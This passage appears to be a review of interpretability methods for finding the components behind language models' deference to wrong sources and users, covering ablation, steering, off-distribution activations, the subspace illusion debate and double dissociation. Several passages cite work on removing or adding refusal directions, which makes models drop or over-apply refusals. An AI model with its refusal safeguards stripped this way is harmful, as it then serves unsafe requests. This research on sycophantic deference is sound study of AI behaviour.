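If removing a component stops a model from deferring, this suggests that the component was necessary for deference under the conditions tested, which include the model, prompts, layer and replacement value. If adding the component makes a model defer when it otherwise would not, this suggests that the component can be sufficient, given everything else the network is doing. Kumar and Chopra added their authority direction to plain questions with no source in the prompt. At the strongest setting for each model, OLMo-3.1 switched to the wrong answer on 58.8 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-OSS on 32.7 per cent, OLMo-2 on 19.0 per cent and Qwen3.5 on 16.1 per cent.

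Neither result implies the other. Removing a component that normally produces the behaviour may have little effect if later layers compensate, and adding one may work through a route the network never uses on its own. The two tests can also give different counts of components. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions all had much the same effect on refusal rates when added. But with the direction for unsafe requests removed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities, which steering alone would not have shown.

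A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It can succeed using information that no later layer uses, so its success alone is not evidence that the information is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In Gemma-4, Kumar and Chopra's fitted direction tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but removing it lowered the model's agreement with wrong sources only from 58.7 to 55.8 per cent. Adding it changed at most 10.6 per cent of answers, and a rerun of the same configuration changed 1.7 per cent. Gemma-4 follows verified sources, so it presumably acts on the endorsement through something other than this direction.

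### Activations the network never produces

All these inferences assume that the network could plausibly have produced the altered activation, which is often false. Suppose that natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc although both numbers come from natural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including mean-difference vectors and distributed alignment search (DAS), produce such unnatural activations. DAS uses gradient descent to learn which part of an activation to swap between prompts.

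They call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Which label applies depends on the claim. A developer who only wants a model to stop deferring may not care how the intervention achieves it, but someone counting the mechanisms behind deference does care.

Grant and colleagues build a small network in which ordinary steering produces the pernicious case. The network sorts activations of four numbers into class A or class B. Its three units each output zero when their input is negative, and it answers A if their total is positive. Natural A activations turn on the first or second unit. The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on natural data. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to a natural B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).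 The third unit's input is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, the other two units stay at zero, and the network answers A.

An experimenter would count this as a success, although the answer came entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. The same vector also flips the other B activation in the example, (0, 0, 1, 1), but through the first unit, which natural A inputs use. One intervention can therefore work through the network's own mechanism on some prompts, and on others through a mechanism that natural inputs never activate.

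Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from the natural distribution, and testing it in several contexts. Distance alone is a poor warning sign. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour did not change. Liu and Chen then intervened on the activations and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

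In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". A standard measure, the distance to the nearest natural activation, should be larger for successes that used a planted pathway than for genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored the measure by how often this was true when they compared one success of each kind. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, where guessing gives 0.5. They suggest that planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

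Liu and Chen got better results from a check further along the network. They limited each later MLP neuron to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This check scored 0.82 or more for pathways that drove neurons outside their usual range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range but the combination was unnatural, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Researchers still have no dependable way to detect that case.

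### The subspace illusion debate

The worry about hidden pathways goes back to a dispute from 2023 about patching, which copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. To patch along a direction v, the experimenter gives h the value that a source activation s has along v:

h′ = h + (s·v − h·v)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. The network copies its input to the first and third units and leaves the second at zero. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns its input. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is never active.

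An input of 1 gives the hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the source along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that doesn't involve the third unit, changes the first activation to (3, 2, 1). The patch uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second one, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, which wrongly suggests that the network stores its input along the patched direction.

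Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like Li and Janson's. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would reverse the model's representation of which name came first, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Patching along the direction erased 46.7 per cent of the preference, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened it. The direction's effect fell to 13.5 per cent when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. In the same test, the effect of a direction they found in the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and they argue that residual-stream directions are less prone to the illusion. Directions for deference usually come from the residual stream, so this argument is somewhat reassuring.

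Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the genuine direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the shortened vector to that length gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same line. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates genuine directions from misleading ones.

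Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's chosen name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the model's preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The dispute stems from a disagreement about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that natural activations vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually include some of that variation, which they don't consider illusory. Makelov and colleagues hold that a direction that works only because of the ignored part describes a route the network does not use.

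Later work offers a comparison that doesn't require settling what an illusion is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the entire activation at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the direction + effect of the rest

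A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole component only if the rest of the component has an opposing effect. In Makelov and colleagues' MLP layer, the whole layer had an effect of −8 and the direction had an effect of 46.7, so the rest must have contributed roughly −55. Their residual-stream direction, which they consider faithful, also had a larger effect (140.7) than the whole residual stream (123.6). A larger effect than the whole does not prove that a direction is spurious, but it is not evidence of a cleaner component either.

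Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual objective for training these directions with DAS, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the model's whole final state did. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole state, the learned effect came close to that target across fourteen models.

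Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in models and showed that such training can find them too. On the task with "he" and "she", when a planted pathway drove neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of directions trained in its presence depended mostly on it. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when they excluded the most prominent natural directions from the search. Up to about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement then relied on such activity, depending on how many directions they excluded. These results suggest that hidden pathways that drive neurons out of range are rare in ordinary use. Subtler ones could still be common, because the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of planted cases in which every neuron stayed within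 its normal range.

A difference in means is safer than a trained direction in this respect because researchers don't fit it to the intervention's effect. It becomes less safe if they then search for the layer and strength that produce the largest effect.

### Choosing the layer and strength

Suppose a direction has no effect at any of 20 layers and 5 strengths, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the largest of the 100 measured changes would average about 7.5 points. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a confidence interval calculated only for the setting with the largest change does not account for it. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge this problem in the results they report from the strongest setting in a sweep. They repeated some of those tests with the items split in half, sometimes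 with different settings.

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Kumar and Chopra did this for contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method they used for comparison. They fitted its direction on 800 questions, searched every layer and nine strengths on 200 others, and tested the best setting on 512 new ones. Testing on held-out prompts removes the advantage of a lucky setting, but it doesn't show whether the chosen setting works through a natural pathway. A researcher still needs to compare it with whole-state patching or check the later layers for unusual activity.

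### Controls for general disruption

Pushing activations far enough in any direction changes some of a model's answers. Experimenters therefore repeat the intervention with random directions at the same layer and strength as a control, as Joad and colleagues did when they steered with features associated with refusal.

For projection removal, a random direction is too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector captures on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A fairer control matches the size of the change as well as the length of the vector. One option is to shuffle the labels "endorsed" and "plain" before computing the difference in means, which tends to give a direction along which activations naturally vary. Kumar and Chopra used shuffled labels as a control for steering, and the rate of changed answers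 stayed at its baseline. They also tried a factual note in the same format as the endorsement, which changed no more than 2.9 per cent of answers.

Testing a range of strengths gives a dose-response curve. If a direction controls deference, small amounts should have small effects, and reversing the sign should usually reverse them. A sudden jump at high strength, especially if the model's writing also breaks down, more likely means that the activations have left the range the network can handle. Raw strengths do not compare well between models. Joad and colleagues used 100 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. Strength is more informative when expressed as a multiple of the natural gap between the two sets of prompts, which was 5 in the example above.

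The curve should also cover prompts on which the behaviour ought not to change. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, their models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until they refused nearly everything. For deference, this means plotting how often the model accepts correct endorsements alongside how often it accepts wrong ones.

Capability checks test whether an ablation has damaged more than its target. After removing the authority direction, Kumar and Chopra tested each model on 300 knowledge and reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They detected no loss of accuracy, but with so few questions the confidence intervals allowed for losses of roughly 6 to 14 percentage points. They also did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source. A model that now ignored every note in its prompt could pass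 both tests, and the ablation would appear to have fixed its deference to wrong sources.

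## Double dissociation and what it can prove

Suppose that ablating a direction lowers a model's deference to users from 60 to 20 per cent, but its deference to cited sources only from 80 to 75. A single mechanism could produce this result, even though it looks like evidence of two. If a source's endorsement influences the model's answer more than a user's does, weakening both influences equally may leave only the source's strong enough to change most answers. Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain injuries to learn how the healthy mind works, have faced this problem since the 1950s.

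### Why one dissociation is weak

Damage produces a dissociation when it impairs one task and spares another. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each. Shallice calls such a result a resource artefact, meaning that both tasks depend on the same system but one needs more of its resources (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*).

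In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. If patient A fails at task 1 but succeeds at task 2, and patient B does the reverse, the tasks' relative difficulty alone cannot explain both results. Teuber called this pair of results a double dissociation.

Davies uses an example from memory research to show the value of the second patient. In the 1960s the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. After brain surgery, patient HM could hold six digits in mind but could not form new long-term memories. The theory could explain this, because long-term memory would need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. Patient KF had the reverse problem after a head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. When a colleague first described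 KF to him, Shallice replied that the case was theoretically impossible. KF's case led researchers towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

The component view of deference predicts this pattern for users and sources.

### What a crossed pair rules out

Two opposite dissociations are not always enough to prove that two mechanisms are separate. The invented figures below show how often a model still defers after a mild and a severe ablation of a single mechanism.

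| | Defers to users (%) | Defers to sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 80 |
| Mild ablation | 60 | 75 |
| Severe ablation | 30 | 10 |

The mild ablation mainly affects deference to users, and the severe one mainly affects deference to sources. But one mechanism can explain both results if, as it weakens, deference to users declines steadily while deference to sources holds up at first and then collapses.

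Shallice's remedy is to compare the two patients on each task, as well as the two tasks within each patient. Patient A must do better than B on one task and worse on the other. The invented figures fail this test because the severe ablation lowers both rates more than the mild one.

A short proof shows why the test works. Let r be how much of the mechanism remains after an ablation, and let f(r) and g(r) be the resulting rates of deference to users and to sources. Assume that neither rate falls as r rises. Then

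f(r_A) > f(r_B) ⇒ r_A > r_B ⇒ g(r_A) ≥ g(r_B)

Under a single mechanism of this kind, if ablation A leaves more deference to users than ablation B does, A must leave at least as much deference to sources. A crossed result contradicts this, so no such mechanism could have produced it.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that there are two modules. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, credits Dunn and Kirsner with showing in 1988 that inferring modules from a double dissociation cannot be justified in general. The proof, for example, assumes that both rates rise with r. A model might instead have a single setting for whose word to prefer when users and sources conflict. Moving it one way would increase deference to users and reduce deference to sources, and moving it the other way would do the reverse. Two interventions that moved this setting in opposite directions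 would give a crossed result.

Shallice himself described other exceptions, which Davies sets out. Two tasks may both use modules M1 and M2, with one task relying more on M1 and the other more on M2. Partial damage to each module can then produce a double dissociation, although neither module is specific to either task. A double dissociation may also arise without any modules. A patient with a blind patch might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another patient might have the reverse pattern. The two patients form a double dissociation, but the visual field is continuous, with no boundary between the two places. A model might likewise represent credibility on a continuous scale, with anonymous users near one end and textbooks near the other. Ablations that disrupted different parts of the scale would separate users from sources even if the scale had no boundary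 between them.

### Plaut's network

The best-known counterexample comes from a simulation of reading. Patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while patient CAV could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. This double dissociation suggests separate systems for the two kinds of word. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced it by damaging a network that has no such systems.

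Plaut had built the network with Shallice. Activity passes from 32 letter units to 98 units for features of meaning, and from those to 61 units for speech sounds, through a layer of 10 hidden units at each step. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and correct rough patterns into exact ones. The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words. The concrete words had more features of meaning, which was the only systematic difference between the two kinds.

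Plaut and Shallice removed random sets of connections and averaged the results over 50 lesions of each size and location. After they cut 20 per cent of the connections from the letters to the first hidden layer, the network read 52.7 per cent of concrete words and 25.4 per cent of abstract ones. After they cut 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28.4 per cent of concrete words and 42.7 per cent of abstract ones. The averages cross as Shallice's test requires, so a single resource cannot explain them.

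This happens because concrete words have more features than abstract words. Those features activate the clean-up units strongly, so the network can still read concrete words after damage to the direct path from letters to meaning. Abstract words activate the clean-up units weakly and depend more on the direct path. The network uses both sets of connections to read both kinds of word.

Bullinaria accepts the result but regards the dispute as one about the word "module". The two sites contribute in different degrees to the two kinds of word, so damaging them has different effects. Whether the sites count as modules depends on whether a module must be dedicated to one task. A crossed pair of ablations on deference would leave the same question open. A developer who only wants to reduce deference to users could still use the result, but it would not show that either component is dedicated to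 users or to sources.

Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size and found that random damage to either site could produce either deficit, which is a reason to distrust studies of single patients. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network are the expected tails of a bell curve. Someone who ablates hundreds of attention heads and reports the two with the most opposite effects, without retesting them on new prompts, risks mistaking such extremes for a real dissociation.

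Network size also matters. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations in small networks disappeared as the networks grew, leaving only single dissociations. Bullinaria attributes the apparent double dissociations to hidden units whose individual signals are so large that each unit acts almost as a module. Many individual contributions to an output exceeded the sum of all contributions in a network with 30 hidden units, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel, but very few did in a network with 100. Bullinaria does not dismiss Plaut's result as an artifact of small network size, since the difference between the words explains it.

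Even in a large, distributed network, a crossed pair may not reflect modules. In Bullinaria's simulations, items survive damage better if they follow a regular pattern or appeared often in training. If the irregular items are common and the regular ones rare, each set has one of these advantages, and damage spread across the whole network can produce a strong double dissociation. Prompts that cite users may differ from prompts that cite sources in similar ways, such as how familiar their wording is or how confident the model was in its first answer. Experimenters therefore need to match the prompts on such factors before they attribute a crossed result to who made the claim.

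### Whether damage stays local

Inference from damage also depends on the assumption that undamaged components keep working as they did before. Farah (1994) calls this the locality assumption and criticises it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. If it is false, a patient's behaviour reflects both the loss of one component and changes in the others.

In a transformer, for example, an attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to a source's note, 0.3 to a user's claim and 0.1 to everything else. If an experimenter blocks attention to the note and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, the user's share rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Deference to the source falls and deference to the user may rise, although the experimenter changed nothing specific to users. The experimenter might misread the rise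 as evidence that the source mechanism normally suppresses a separate user mechanism.

Farah's critics questioned whether locality was the right target. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how her own computational models violate it. Plaut stated his position in the title of a 1994 paper, *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*. After a lesion to his reading network, the remaining connections keep their strengths and the units follow the same rules, which is consistent with locality. The inference to modules still fails because the network's parts do not correspond to kinds of word.

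The two problems need different checks. To test locality, an experimenter can record the activity of the supposed user component before and after ablating the source component. A neurologist cannot go back and record a patient's brain before it was damaged. To test whether a component is dedicated to one form of deference, the experimenter must also measure its effects on other behaviours.

Ablation experiments also avoid one complication of brain injury, because the network does not learn between the damage and the test. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and found only a small difference in how well it could still read different kinds of word. After they retrained the damaged network, the difference became a strong dissociation. A developer who removes a component and then fine-tunes the model may therefore see a dissociation that the fine-tuning helped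 to create.

### Evidence without proof

Defenders of double dissociation treat it as evidence for modularity, not proof. Shallice complained in 1988 that psychologists had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". Davies argues that the method never needed such force because it works by inference to the best explanation, as most science does, and only has to shift the balance of support between rival theories. KF's memory shifted that balance because the leading theory could not explain it and a rival could.

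Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expect evidence from damage to remain informative about distributed network models of spelling in which the boundaries between modules are blurred. Chater is more sceptical. He denies that, as a general principle, double dissociation can reliably reveal cognitive structure, but he accepts that a single dissociation can be a problem for a particular theory. For instance, some patients can read whole words but not invented ones, which is hard for some network models of reading to explain.

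Failing to find a double dissociation is no more conclusive than finding one. Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations typically will not reveal the modules of a modular system. The absence of a double dissociation between deference to users and deference to sources would therefore be weak evidence that deference is a single disposition.

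Davies holds that an ablation experiment is informative only to the extent that it distinguishes between rival explanations. A crossed result would be strong evidence against the simplest rival here, a single mechanism that discounts users. It would be much weaker evidence against a shared mechanism with separate inputs for users and sources, because damaging one input would also spare the form of deference that depends on the other.

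### Looking beyond neurons

A surgeon or an accident damages particular places in a brain, but an experimenter can remove any combination of activity from an artificial network. This freedom makes it possible to find separate functions that share every neuron. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for them by transforming an activation h with a matrix Q and dividing the result into three blocks:

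z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Ablating function A means setting z_A to zero and transforming back with the inverse of Q. Q has three levels of freedom, each including the ones before it. At the strictest level, Q only reorders the numbers in h, so each block is a set of neurons. At the next level, Q can rotate the space, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another. At the loosest, Q can be any invertible matrix that doesn't distort the space too much, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

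When two directions overlap, removing one by projection also removes part of the other. Suppose a user's claim adds activity along u = (1, 0) and a source's note adds activity along w = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. An activation with 2 units of the first and 5 of the second is 2u + 5w = (5, 4). Projecting out u leaves (0, 4), which also removes the 3 units that the source contributed along u. A linear decomposition can subtract 2u alone, leaving the source's full contribution, 5w = (3, 4).

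This is a practical concern because the cosines between Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions are 0.90 to 0.99. To separate directions this similar, Q must stretch the space unevenly. The ratio of its greatest stretch to its least, called the condition number, is at least 2 in the example and would be at least 14 for a cosine of 0.99. This uneven stretching increases the effect of small errors in estimating the directions.

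Saha and colleagues measure the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the two ablations target, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the tasks they should spare. The index is the smaller intended effect minus the larger side effect. Any positive value means that the two ablations show the crossover that Shallice requires.

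One of their experiments illustrates the calculation. Networks of 256 units received noisy information about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. The table gives the networks' accuracy before and after each ablation.

| | Motion (%) | Colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Without the motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Without the colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
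| Without the remaining activity | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This result is stronger than it appears, because a network reduced to guessing still scores 50 per cent on a two-way choice and so loses only about 0.37, which leaves the index little room to go higher. Indices from tasks with different guessing rates are therefore not directly comparable. Only the linear decomposition worked in these networks; sets of neurons and orthogonal subspaces both scored close to zero.

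Removing the activity that belonged to neither subspace (last row of the table) lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. So two functions can show a nearly perfect double dissociation and still depend on a large shared component. For deference, a double dissociation between users and sources would be compatible with Kumar and Chopra's suggestion of a shared endorsement signal and a smaller signal for who gave the endorsement.

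In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues used networks that had learned eleven tasks and compared two of those tasks, which have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, which keeps each unit's output positive, and others used tanh, which lets it range from −1 to 1. Judged by how much each unit's activity varied in each task, 74 per cent of units in the softplus networks specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

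| Parts ablated | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who ablated only neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks use the same components for both tasks. Likewise, failing to find separate neurons or attention heads for two forms of deference would not show that the two forms share a mechanism.

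Ablating a single direction can also miss the separation. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the direction that best predicted each kind of evidence. The two directions were almost at right angles and explained about 77 and 76 per cent of the variance in the evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The linear decomposition needed subspaces of about 15 dimensions to reach its full effect. Most ablations of deference remove one direction, so a null result may only mean that the behaviour uses more dimensions than the experimenter removed.

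### Finding modules or constructing them

More freedom in choosing Q also makes it easier to fit a separation that means little, but Saha and colleagues found that this freedom alone did not produce a double dissociation. For each motion and colour network, they tried 100 random matrices that stretched the space as much as the learned one, and the average index was 0.0009. Matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for those trained on the real answers. The index also stayed low, as it should have, when one task was to compare two stimuli and the other added a delay between them, never exceeding 0.052 even at the most favourable settings.

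The size of the index is less certain. In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues checked each decomposition every 100 rounds of training and kept the version that scored highest on a proxy for the index. This could inflate the result, although they measured the final effect on 500 new trials per task. The search can also miss good solutions. In the softplus networks, it reached only 0.70 at the linear level, compared with 0.73 for subspaces at right angles, even though the linear level includes every rotation and its best possible score must therefore be at least 0.73.

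It is harder to show that a network has one natural set of parts. Saha and colleagues train each subspace to contain enough information for its task, and their controls show that success depends on real structure in the network's activity, but not that the division is unique. Another researcher might divide the same activity by the direction of the response rather than by task and obtain another double dissociation. The patch of wing in Weber's flies raised the same problem. An experimenter who looks for a user subspace and a source subspace may find both, even if the network's main division is between confident and hesitant claims.

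The evidence from large pretrained models is weaker. Saha and colleagues' experiments on these models test retrieval, although their paper's abstract describes content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, as dissociating "under subspace ablation". For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 styles to make 10,000 test images, then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours shared its scene in one subspace and its style in the other. In Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace were. The equivalent ratio for content was 5.3. With sets of neurons instead of subspaces, both ratios were close to 1, the value for no separation. The language tests similarly involved retrieving sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical form.

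These results show that a linear map can separate the information. Like a successful probe, they do not show that the model uses each subspace for a different purpose, because nobody removed a subspace and measured what the model could no longer do. Saha and colleagues name that experiment as the natural next step.

### Separate wiring and separate function

A network can also have separate parts that do not do separate jobs. It is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups, and functionally modular if the groups do different jobs. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks in which they could control structural modularity and measure functional modularity.

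Each network had two groups of 100 units, and each group saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The groups only needed to tell each other whether their digit was odd or even, so each could have specialised in recognising its own. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that the network had, and calculated structural modularity as

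Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

This Q is a score, unrelated to the matrix above. It ranges from 0, when every possible connection exists, to 0.5, when no connections link the groups. The researchers measured specialisation by retraining a small output layer to name each digit, by finding which weights mattered most for each digit, and by checking which digit each group's activity followed.

All three measures rose with structural modularity, but very unevenly. There was little or no specialisation at Q = 0.35, where about 18 per cent of the possible connections between groups were present. Two of the measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. The measure based on weights rose substantially from about Q = 0.4.

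These networks were small and had one simple task, so the thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results make it risky to infer separate functions from a moderately separated layout. In a transformer, the boundaries between layers and attention heads are an even less reliable guide to the boundaries between forms of deference, because all layers and heads read from and add to the same residual stream.

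## Testing whether two components act independently

Suppose that removing one component mainly lowers a model's deference to users, and removing another mainly lowers its deference to sources. These results show that the two removals have different effects, but a component-level explanation of deference also requires that each component still work without the other and that the two together account for most of the behaviour. If the components act independently, a researcher can predict the effect of removing both from the effects of removing each one alone.

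### Directions at right angles

Researchers often take two directions to be independent when they are at right angles. If v and r are unit vectors and r·v = 0, projecting v out of an activation x leaves the part along r as it was:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

But this is only true at the layer where the experimenter intervenes, because the next layer computes its update from the altered activation. Suppose the residual stream contains a source signal of 2 and a user signal of 3, in directions at right angles to each other, and the next layer adds half the source signal to the user signal. The user signal normally becomes 4, but it stays at 3 if the experimenter first removes the source signal.

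Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same thing in real models. They trained a second refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction for refusal. They removed each direction in turn while the model processed 128 harmful requests, and tracked the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. Removing either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

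They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l under study,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l without μ, λ)

cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l without λ, μ)

Here x_l is the activation in an ordinary run, and "x_l without μ" is the activation in a run where the experimenter removes μ at every layer. Ablating one direction must leave the other's expression unchanged throughout the network.

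In practice the criterion needs some tolerance, because removing μ shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine with λ even if the amount of λ stays the same. If μ makes up 1 per cent of the activation's squared length, the cosine rises by about 0.5 per cent. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the cosine fell, so shortening can't explain their result.

Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions overlap so much that they would have trouble meeting this criterion even before later layers had any effect. If an activation lies wholly along one direction, projecting out another direction at cosine c to it leaves only 1 − c² of the original amount along the first. That is 19 per cent at the lowest cosine they measured and 2 per cent at the highest.

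However, a high cosine doesn't prove that two features are the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost the same direction. It also proves that a network can write a feature in one direction and a later component can read it using a direction almost at right angles to the first. For example, a component with weights (1, 10) reads a value of 1 from the activation (1, 0), although the cosine between them is only about 0.1. Neither result holds if all the vectors have lengths close to one, but trained networks need not meet that condition.

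Representational independence also concerns only how strongly the network expresses each direction. Two signals could pass this test and still not cause deference independently, because both could feed into a later component that makes the model defer whenever their total is high enough.

Another proposed test is whether the order of two interventions matters. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applied two directions connected with moral judgement at layers 5 and 10 of a model, then swapped them. The two orders differed by 0.719 on average, compared with 0.915 for 100 random pairs of directions, and the paper treats this as consistent with independent pathways. The evidence is weak, since about 8 per cent of the random pairs depended less on order. The test also cannot distinguish independence from complete overlap, because swapping two identical directions would change nothing.

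### Removing both components

A more direct test is to remove both components and look at the behaviour. Suppose a researcher writes prompts in which a user and a cited source give the same wrong answer. Component A seems to carry the source's influence and component B the user's. The model defers on 80 per cent of the prompts when intact, 50 per cent without A and 60 per cent without B.

If the effects are independent and add up in percentage points, removing both should cost 30 + 20 = 50 points and leave deference at 30 per cent. If they add up in log-odds, it is easier to work with the odds themselves, because adding log-odds means multiplying odds. The intact model's odds of deferring are 4 to 1. Removing A divides them by 4, giving 1 to 1, and removing B multiplies them by 3/8, giving 1.5 to 1. Removing both should therefore give

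4 × 1/4 × 3/8 = 0.375

which is a rate of 0.375/1.375, or about 27 per cent.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version of this bookkeeping. For two components it reduces to

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

A negative interaction means that each component matters less once the other is gone, and a positive one means that it matters more.

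Suppose the researcher removes both components and deference is still 50 per cent. The interaction is then −20 percentage points, and removing B makes no further difference once A is gone. One explanation is that B acts through A, as it would if the user's agreement influenced the model only by making the source's note more convincing. Another is that the two overlap, so that A already contains whatever B contributes. To distinguish these, the researcher can record A's activity while removing B. A's activity should change if B feeds into A, but needn't change if the two carry the same information in parallel. The figures don't fit A acting only through B, because removing A would then lower deference no more than removing B does.

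Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the first pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing between two names. Some attention heads detect which name has appeared twice, and others use that name's position to steer the model away from it. The interaction was negative in all 36 pairs with one head from each group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a case of overlap in four models. Removing five heads that help to continue repeated text had one effect, and separately removing the rest of their group had another. The sum of these two effects was well over the effect of removing the whole group.

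Now suppose that removing both components lowers deference to 5 per cent. The joint effect is 75 points, 25 more than the sum of the separate effects. Removing B lowers deference by 20 points while A is present but by 45 once A is gone, so each component partly compensates for the loss of the other. This might happen if one endorsement is enough to make the model defer on most questions and a second adds little.

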